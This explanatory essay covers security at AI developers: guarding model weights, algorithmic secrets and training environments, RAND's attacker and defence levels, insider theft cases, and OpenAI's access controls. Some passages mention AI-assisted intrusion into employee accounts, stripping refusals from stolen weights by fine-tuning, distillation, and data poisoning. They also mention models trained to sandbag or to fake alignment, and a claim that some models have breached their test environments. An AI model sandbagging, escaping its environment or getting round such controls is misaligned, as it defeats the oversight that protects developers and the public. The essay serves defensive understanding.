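# Cybersecurity as part of AI safety: access to training environments, need-to-know secrets and penetration testing at AI developers

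## What do AI developers have to protect, and from whom?

Cybersecurity at AI developers means protecting trained AI models, and the research and computers used to make them, from people who would steal or alter them. Much of it is ordinary corporate security, such as passwords, locked doors and software updates. It has become a subject of its own because the most capable models, called frontier models, are very expensive to make but cheap to copy. Several developers also count protecting these models as part of AI safety, alongside testing them for dangerous behaviour.

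On 21 May 2024, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices for an international AI summit in Seoul. The list covers security alongside child protection and election integrity. Its eighth practice includes "restricting access to training environments and high-value algorithmic secrets", which OpenAI shares only "on a need-to-know basis", and "internal and external penetration testing, a bug bounty program, and more" (OpenAI, 2024). A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its weaknesses, and a bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report them. OpenAI also wrote that it would need to strengthen its security until it could withstand attacks by sophisticated state actors. This is the company's own account, and it includes no test results or figures on how many people have access.

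### From research idea to stored weights

A model starts with ideas, such as a change to the design of the network, a better way to clean data or a cheaper way to train. The unpublished ones are algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, calls them "algorithmic insights" and defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Its worked example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who learned the core of that method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Together, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance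 about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers then turn the idea into code and test it, which spreads it to a code repository, design documents, chat messages and several people's heads. According to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain its models' weights.

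Training also needs data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study on which most later discussion of the subject builds, repeats a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on more than ten terabytes. Raw data is often the least exclusive thing a developer holds, since much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers. The methods for selecting and cleaning it can be worth more to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count these methods among the secrets, but not the raw datasets.

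The training environment is the computers, storage and networks, and everything on them, that a developer uses to train and test a model before release. During a training run, thousands of processors repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The environment is worth protecting in its own right because an intruder who controls it can reach the code, the data and the partly trained model from one place, and can change the model during training.

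The training run produces a file of those numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of everything that goes into building a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that direct access to the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought the true figure was higher because training costs leave out talent and infrastructure.

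A thief with the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Most developers of closed models run them on their own or rented machines and let customers send questions over the internet, so the developers can refuse requests and ban accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that once people hold the weights themselves, "those safeguards are gone". He was speaking of models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

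Weights are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. Frontier weights run to terabytes, a developer can keep them on a few servers, and most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file. An algorithmic secret may be short enough to pass on in a few sentences of conversation. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, though it may then remain useful for several generations of models.

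Some copying doesn't require access to the file or the secret. In distillation, a company puts a very large number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies say that six China-based firms ran large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Better storage security doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to monitor and limit the questions.

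### Theft, tampering and the basic rules

Security engineers call theft a loss of confidentiality, because someone has information they should not have. They call tampering a loss of integrity, because someone has altered the model, or the data or code that shapes it. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy and may never learn of the theft. After tampering, it can restore a clean version if it notices the change and has kept one. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends backups from which a firm can quickly recover a model after corruption, tampering or loss. Tampering can also lead to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a possible attack in which an adversary plants material in the training data to make the finished model leak secrets.

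Both RAND studies focus on confidentiality, which is why the 2024 one omits training-data poisoning from its list of attacks. Their scales are a poor guide to how well a developer could stop someone from secretly changing a model.

Most of the defences rest on a few old rules. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. A program that charts the progress of a training run needs to read the run's logs but does not need access to the weights. Need-to-know applies a similar rule to information, sharing it only with people whose work requires it. Even a senior executive does not get to read about a training method they have no part in. The Frontier Model Forum adds quorum-based access, which requires two or more administrators to act together on a critical task so that one careless or dishonest person cannot carry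 it out alone.

A 2023 breach at OpenAI showed the risk of letting many people see sensitive information. An outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only the chat channels open to the whole company. This is somewhat reassuring about the security of the model's weights, but less so about what staff had discussed in those channels.

Egress control limits what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. It suits model weights because they are so large. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such speed limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Speed limits don't protect secrets short enough to share in a conversation.

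An insider threat is harm by someone who already has legitimate access, or by an outsider working through that person's account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found a concealed device in a room it used for highly confidential meetings. Prosecutors later said that the engineer had been in contact with a Saudi royal and that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). No source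 here treats these allegations as proven. If they are true, the device was meant to capture conversations, which file-server controls cannot protect.

### A scale of attackers and defences

A disgruntled engineer, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences, so security has to be defined against a particular kind of attacker. RAND's 2024 study therefore set out five classes of attacker (operational capacities, OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets.

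| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for an easy target | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
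| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

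The wording in the last column is deliberately weaker further down. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. At SL2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and has outsiders review its defences. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, with the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except where a working product needs them. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about as much, though the measures only partly overlap.

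To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, senior staff of frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if its researchers found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public.

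The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the vector it addressed. Eight vectors were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation, because defences interact and need some redundancy.

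The scale is therefore an organised body of expert opinion. Its scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of the views it heard, not true averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but hardly agreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence about the top of the scale is thin because only detected attacks become known, so RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat.

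The scores also describe a single operation, but a developer faces many. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If each attack had a one in fifty chance of working and a state made a hundred independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be about 87 per cent. A developer also can't make up for a weak spot by spending more elsewhere. If a second copy of the weights is forgotten on a poorly guarded machine, an attacker can steal that copy however well the first is protected.

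Staff and budget may be becoming less reliable measures of what an attacker can do. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Three people is a small team by RAND's measure. This case is a reason to treat the 2024 estimates of what a team of that size can do as a minimum, though one case does not show that AI has moved every attacker up a class.

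RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, and noted that a developer would have a much harder time if its own government were prepared to use state power against it. Determining which level of the scale a particular developer has reached requires examining that developer. RAND also did not try to settle which models should have which level of security. It excluded models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure. It gave danger to the public as one reason to consider weights critical, and described the assessment of that danger as a field still in its infancy.

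## Why is protecting them counted as AI safety?

A company can lose a valuable secret without anyone outside it coming to harm. Developers who count security as part of AI safety are making a further claim, that theft or tampering would put the public in danger. The claim usually rests on four premises:

1. Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's refusals and monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw it.
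2. Whoever steals algorithmic secrets can catch up with the leading developers, which leaves less time for safety work.
3. An intruder in the training environment could change a model's behaviour without anyone noticing.
4. Capable intruders are trying.

The argument holds only if the last premise and at least one of the others are true. There is stronger evidence for some premises than for others, and they do not all give reasons to guard the same things.

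### Stolen weights run without safeguards

A thief who runs stolen weights escapes the developer's monitoring and bans, but some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that a thief can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. He drew this lesson from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama, which showed that people could easily get around refusals added on top of a trained model. He did not consider the leak a major security event, because Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it.

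Safety testing produces some of the files most worth stealing, and a thief may not even have to remove safeguards from them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 opinion piece from Attack Surface AI, describes models that companies keep for their own use. Some are "helpful-only" versions without the trained-in safeguards, which staff use for safety evaluations. Others have had extra training in a dangerous field such as biology, so that researchers can learn the worst that a released model might do.

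Nevo said that whether a stolen model still matters after a few months depends on what the thief wants. Models age quickly, which matters in economic competition between countries, though a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, and a model that can help with that can still do so after its maker releases a better one.

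The safety argument therefore depends on whether the model can help with something terrible, and in 2024 there was little evidence that any could. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that if someone else owned her company's latest technology, it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. Nevo also spoke mostly of the near future. His example of malice was ChaosGPT, a program that someone built on GPT-4 within a month of GPT-4's launch and instructed to try to destroy humanity. It failed, but he took it as a sign that some people would misuse a more capable model if they had one.

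The assessment has since changed, at least for hacking. Attack Surface AI cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that models are rapidly getting better at cyberattacks without human help, and says that the UK's AI Security Institute has corroborated this. It suggests that such systems may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. For biology, it only forecasts that a similar jump is plausible within six to twelve months. The argument from stolen weights is therefore much stronger than when OpenAI published its list of safety practices in May 2024.

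Stealing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download another with the same dangerous abilities. The argument for strict protection therefore applies to models that are ahead of anything public in some dangerous respect, including unreleased ones. Attack Surface AI reaches much the same conclusion and proposes stronger default security for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one.

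### Stolen methods shorten a lead

The argument about algorithmic secrets is less direct, because a stolen method harms nobody until someone builds a model with it. According to RAND, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell to about an eighth in two years. By stealing the leader's methods, a rival two years behind could have matched the leader's results with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise have needed.

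That rate is a historical average over many methods of very different value. For more recent years, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring about a threefold gain a year, nearly the same pace. The computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplied together, these give roughly a fifteenfold annual increase in "effective compute", meaning raw computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it.

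Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single model's weights, because one method can help build many models. Most criminals and terrorists lack the means to use a stolen method, though they could sell it to someone better equipped. The exceptions are techniques that improve a model after its main training or get better answers from it while it runs. Many of these are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model it has downloaded for free, and RAND suggests they may deserve particular attention.

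Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate the value of good methods. Its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. However, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, and analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Still, RAND attributes the success at least partly to algorithmic innovation. This supports the claim that good methods can make up for scarce hardware, but it also shows a limit of secrecy, since a rival with good researchers can invent its own methods.

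The other half of the premise, besides catching up, is that the leader would use its lead to make AI safer. The best-known argument for this half comes from an advocate.

### Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI. After a hacker got into the company's internal messaging in 2023, he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. According to The Star, he said the company's stated reason was a leak of other information and called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Later that year he published "Lock Down the Labs" in his essay series Situational Awareness.

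Aschenbrenner's essay assumes that companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything a human brain can, by about 2027. He therefore thought it was more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets than weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but that researchers were already working out the methods that would produce AGI, and China could use those methods whenever it obtained them. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

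Security matters to safety because it can preserve time for safety research. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems eventually to do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress enormously. A country with a lead of one or two years could then spend an extra six months, say, on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. With a lead of only one or two months, it would have to take large risks to stay ahead. He most feared the theft of the weights of a model that could automate AI research, because the thief could start automating its own research at once.

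Some people objected that strict security would slow American companies down too much. He replied that a 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but the country would be better off if all of them accepted it, because a lead that grows at 90 per cent speed is better than losing it all. He added that companies could adapt more easily if they tightened security gradually than if they did it all at once in a crisis. Others objected that the United States would stay ahead even if secrets leaked. He thought China might be able to build more computing capacity, and that even if it could not, it would still matter how long the American lead was.

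Aschenbrenner wrote that secrets could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of secret progress and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he allowed for further gains from entirely new approaches, but the higher figure needs a very long lead.

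It is hard to tell whether his forecast of a leak came true. The 24 months ended in mid-2026, but a successful theft might leave no public trace. Chinese companies have made strong models, but independent invention, published research and copying from the outputs of American models could each partly explain this.

He also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to check against, and led the German project to choose a worse approach. The benefit of secrecy in this case depended on the rival's mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some AI innovations give an advantage for only weeks before others find them, while others may remain valuable for years. The graphite case is more relevant to the longer-lasting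 secrets.

I think many readers will find the step from having a lead to using it well the weakest part of the argument. Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies put commercial interests ahead of security whenever the two conflicted, so it's not obvious why they would give up months of their lead for safety research. He might answer that the government would be heavily involved by then, since he thought only a government could provide the necessary security. In that case, the safety benefit would depend on what the government did with the time.

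### Tampering could change a model's behaviour

A model that someone has secretly altered could harm people who trust it because they got it from the developer in the normal way. Researchers already train models to misbehave on purpose so that the behaviour can be studied, and they call these models "model organisms". Attack Surface AI lists examples, including models trained to "sandbag", or hide their abilities in tests, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. An intruder with enough control over training could try to produce the same behaviour, and a model that sandbags might pass the tests meant to catch it.

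It is unclear whether an intruder could do this unnoticed, but the closest precedent is an attack on ordinary software that began in 2019. Intruders got into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing other organisations' networks. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that they altered its product during assembly, so the company's programmers saw nothing wrong in their code. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered software. The intruders then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for further attacks, and had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. Investigators believe that a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service was responsible.

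A training run resembles that assembly process in that people write the code and prepare the data but do not write the final product directly. Model weights are also harder to inspect than software, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from a list of numbers the way a programmer reads code. This makes the premise plausible, but it has the least direct evidence of the premises about harm. None of the thefts and breaches discussed below involved an altered model. RAND's studies deal mainly with theft, and Nevo described integrity as "a whole additional world" of work.

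Control of the training environment also matters for safety because a model might itself try to escape that environment or interfere with it. Some models have already breached the environments in which developers were testing them. Situational Awareness calls security the first line of defence against AI systems that are out of control. On this view, developers need strong barriers even if no outsider is interested in their work.

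### Who has tried

The case a court has examined most closely is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account over about a year. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Meanwhile, Ding joined investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and then founded another. One of his company's documents said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

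Ding argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. His lawyer told the jury that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury found him guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft as being for China's benefit.

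On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage verdicts and upheld the theft convictions, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, which is quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

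On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). According to Mint, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing, which is hard to reconcile with his own earlier description. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

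The court found that an insider stole trade secrets about AI infrastructure. It did not find that he worked for a state, and he was not accused of taking model weights. The more worrying detail for security may be how long the theft went on. If a disorganised thief could copy files for about a year at Google, whose security Situational Awareness described as probably the best of any AI developer, a careful one might do better.

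The evidence for the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is weaker. No court has examined it, and the account in The Star comes from two people who spoke anonymously. They said the hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right, but no outside investigator seems to have had the chance to check at the time.

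Attack Surface AI relays reports of a more recent incident, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. This happened in April 2026, on the day the model's limited release began. The group could apparently use the model, which is serious because Anthropic had chosen not to release it widely, but using a model is not the same as having its weights. Companies also lose secrets through their own mistakes. The same piece lists two at Anthropic that spring, one that revealed information about Mythos Preview early and one that exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

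Most claims of copying through distillation are allegations by governments or by the companies whose models were allegedly copied. American companies accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to develop its own, including R1. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after the accusations, and that DeepSeek had not commented. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment and not a response to any one incident. They included stricter limits on who could join a project and keeping internal systems offline by default, though these measures do little against distillation. The claim by three US agencies that six China-based firms ran large distillation campaigns is also an accusation, not a court finding.

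Distillation still matters for the safety argument, because the company that makes the copy decides which requests the copy will refuse. But distillation shows only that rivals want the technology, and it is weak evidence of whether intruders can break into a developer's systems.

The public cases involve an employee, an apparent lone hacker and some unauthorised users. None proves that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a frontier developer's weights or methods. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that his "own assumption" was that China received nightly downloads of all American AI research, but he offered no evidence in that passage. What states have done elsewhere is a better reason to plan for attacks by them. The SolarWinds intruders got into major technology companies and several US government departments at once, and AI developers hold secrets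 that governments openly want. A successful operation of that kind could stay hidden for a long time, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence of safety.

### Commercial secrecy and open publication

Security also protects profits, and a company may call something a safety measure when it mainly wants to keep a product from its competitors. Both motives often lead to the same security measures. The motive hardly matters when a company protects the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because the public benefits either way. It matters more for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that when a broadly useful method spreads, its inventor usually suffers commercially, but whether society gains or loses is highly contested.

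The commercial and safety motives for security diverge when security is a net loss for the company. Aschenbrenner's point about slowdowns implies that a company in a race has reason to adopt less protection than the public would want. The motives can also diverge over disclosure. OpenAI's executives had a business reason to keep quiet about the 2023 intrusion once they knew that no customer data was involved, but other developers and the government might have learned something from it. A developer that spends more on security than its commercial interest justifies, or reports its own failures, gives better evidence that it is acting for safety than a developer that only claims to be.

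Supporters of open publication raise a larger objection. According to The Star, Meta argued in 2024 that the dangers of current AI were slim and that sharing code let engineers across the industry find and fix problems. Open publication also lets researchers study models they could never afford to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. If anyone will be able to download a model with the same dangerous ability four months later, guarding the first one can seem like a lot of effort for a short delay.

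The delay may still be useful. Defenders can use it to repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable tool. OpenAI already offers vetted defenders versions of its models that are more permissive on security work, as Attack Surface AI describes. Four months is also an average for general ability, and the gap could be longer in a particular dangerous field, especially for models that companies never release. A developer that intends to publish a model can test it first and hold it back if the results are alarming. Theft removes that choice, so even a committed supporter of open models has a reason to want good security before release.

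The four-month gap weakens the argument more in the case of algorithmic secrets. At the historical rate of progress, four months of better methods are worth only about a 1.4-fold increase in computing power. The comparison is rough, because open-weight developers may have fewer computers but equally good methods, in which case the leading companies have even less of an algorithmic lead to protect. Anyone who wants secrecy to buy time for safety has to believe either that the gap would be much wider without leaks or that a future breakthrough will widen it.

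Secrecy also hinders research, both in daily work and in recruitment. OpenAI cannot legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the New York Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which methods developers should keep secret, but they say the decision should take into account whether a method could enable serious harm, how soon someone else would discover it, the state of competition, and what pace of AI development is desirable. The case for secrecy is stronger for a technique that makes weapons easier to build than for one that improves medical reasoning. Many methods fit neither description, including RAND's example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which RAND says would have made a thief's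 models better aligned as well as more useful. Keeping it secret would have slowed competitors down and left their models less safe.

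## How is people's access to training environments restricted?

Researchers work with unreleased models every day, so a developer cannot block all access to its weights. It has to decide who can access which files, for how long, and what can leave the network. OpenAI's blog post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) describes how the company handled this on the supercomputers it used for training. OpenAI wanted to stop weights, algorithmic secrets and other sensitive material from leaving, while giving researchers enough access to work productively. It treated unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect.

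The system ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used Kubernetes, a program that starts and manages jobs across many computers. OpenAI called its description a snapshot and expected the details to change. It also said its protections for model weights "may include" the ones it listed, so outsiders can't assume that each one was in force everywhere.

### One researcher's request

A researcher at OpenAI who wants to read the weights of an unreleased model first signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which assesses the risk of each new session and flags unusual logins. OpenAI also uses physical security keys internally, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A security key checks both the user's identity and that the login page is genuine, whereas an attacker can intercept a code sent by text message. The keys stop most thieves who have only a stolen password, but they are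 much less useful against an intruder who takes over a laptop after its owner has signed in, and no use against an employee who means harm.

Signing in to a training environment does not automatically give someone access to the model weights. Under role-based access control, each person has one or more roles, each with a fixed set of permissions. Roles limit how much an intruder can reach from one hijacked account, but they work badly if they are too broad. For example, a researcher who needs one folder may ask for a role that gives access to fifty because colleagues already have it.

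To make this less likely, OpenAI put GPT-4 into AccessManager, a service it had built to manage permissions. The researcher searches for the storage that holds the weights, and GPT-4 suggests specific roles that would give access to it. GPT-4 may suggest the wrong role, so the researcher checks the suggestion when making the request. Approvers check it again if the role requires their approval.

OpenAI's AccessManager service sends each access request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Researchers therefore can't grant themselves access or get it from an administrator who knows nothing about the project. OpenAI can set a strict policy for model weights and looser ones for less sensitive resources. The service is also an attractive target, because an intruder who could rewrite its policies could choose the approvers.

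OpenAI requires more than one party to approve access to storage that contains weights, but did not say how many. This requirement should stop a dishonest employee acting alone, or an outsider who controls a single account. It does not stop people who work together, and it does little if approvers grant whatever a trusted colleague asks for. Approvers also judge the request before the researcher has done anything with the files.

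The value of a second approver depends on how separate the approver's account is from the researcher's. If an intruder had an independent one in a hundred chance of taking over each account, the chance of taking over both the researcher's and a particular approver's would be one in ten thousand. In practice the chances are not independent, because both people use the same login system and probably the same kind of laptop. A serious flaw in the login system or the laptops could expose both accounts.

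Permission to use sensitive resources expires after a set period unless someone renews it. This removes access that people no longer need, for example after they change projects. If a researcher needs a model's weights for three days, a three-day permission exposes them through that account for less than 1 per cent of the year, rather than all year under a permanent one. Expiry does not delete copies made during those three days, and it achieves little if people renew their access out of habit.

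Once permission is granted, the researcher's program can read the storage over a private link, which does not cross the public internet. This makes it much harder for outsiders to attack the storage directly, and a thief with valid credentials still needs a way into OpenAI's network. The link does not keep out someone who is already inside that network. Access also requires authentication and authorisation through Azure, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft's security as well as its own.

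Finally, the network blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list (an allowlist), so an intruder who has got past the other controls can't simply send the weights to their own server. OpenAI keeps the list short by using private links to other services where it can. An intruder might still be able to use some of the approved destinations, and the block does not cover anything that a person carries out of the building.

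OpenAI supplements these barriers with systems that look for suspicious activity. It intentionally withheld the details, which is sensible because an intruder who knew what triggers an alarm could try to avoid setting it off. However, outsiders therefore can't judge a large part of the defence. Detection matters most against attacks that the other steps don't prevent, such as misuse by a researcher who was rightly granted access.

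### Build pipelines and exceptions

An intruder who could change the system that handles requests might not need to make one. Software companies use build pipelines, automated systems that test new code and install it on the company's machines. A pipeline often holds passwords and digital keys, and it can change many machines at once. The SolarWinds intruders attacked the company's build pipeline.

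OpenAI limited who could create, open or start the pipelines for its research infrastructure, partly to protect the passwords and keys available to the pipelines. It also restricted access to the machines that ran them. More than one party had to approve any change to the code that the pipeline installed. OpenAI specified in code how each part of its infrastructure should be set up, and the pipeline enforced that setup whenever anyone changed the infrastructure, usually several times a day. If an intruder loosened a setting by hand, the next run should have changed it back.

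These rules cover changes to the infrastructure, but not everything researchers run on it. A researcher may change an experiment many times a day, and a second person would struggle to review every change closely. Reviewers can also miss a harmful change that looks routine, and the pipeline will then install it everywhere.

Research needs change quickly, and OpenAI wrote that it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions to its restrictions, with other controls to compensate. For example, a team might need to reach an outside service that is not on the approved list, and the security staff might allow this for a single job and monitor it more closely. OpenAI did not publish how many exceptions it had or how long they lasted. Those numbers would help a lot in judging the strength of the whole system, because an intruder could exploit a single exception that staff forgot to close.

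### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's later descriptions are mostly less detailed. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was working with partners on "zero-trust" security for projects such as Stargate, its data centre programme. Zero trust means that the system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. That would help with the private link's main weakness, which is that it does little against an intruder who is already inside. OpenAI also said that it used AI agents to help its security staff detect attacks.

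As OpenAI expands abroad, other organisations will operate some of the buildings and equipment around its models. In a statement for partner countries, OpenAI promised that no person or organisation would get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. The promise does not describe how OpenAI would enforce it against someone who runs the building.

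People can also gain unauthorized access through suppliers, as the reported misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview suggests. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires suppliers to review at least quarterly who has access to systems with OpenAI's data. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the supplier must cancel their credentials within one business day. These rules are more specific than those OpenAI gave for its own research environment in 2024. They do not show that OpenAI follows the same rules internally, although it would be odd for the company to demand more of its suppliers than of itself.

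OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes more recent controls. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and protects access to them with multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logs. It also screens and trains employees and contractors. Authorised staff reach an unreleased model's parameters through software interfaces. OpenAI regularly reviews who may use these interfaces, monitors them and limits the rate of use, which makes it harder to extract a lot of information.

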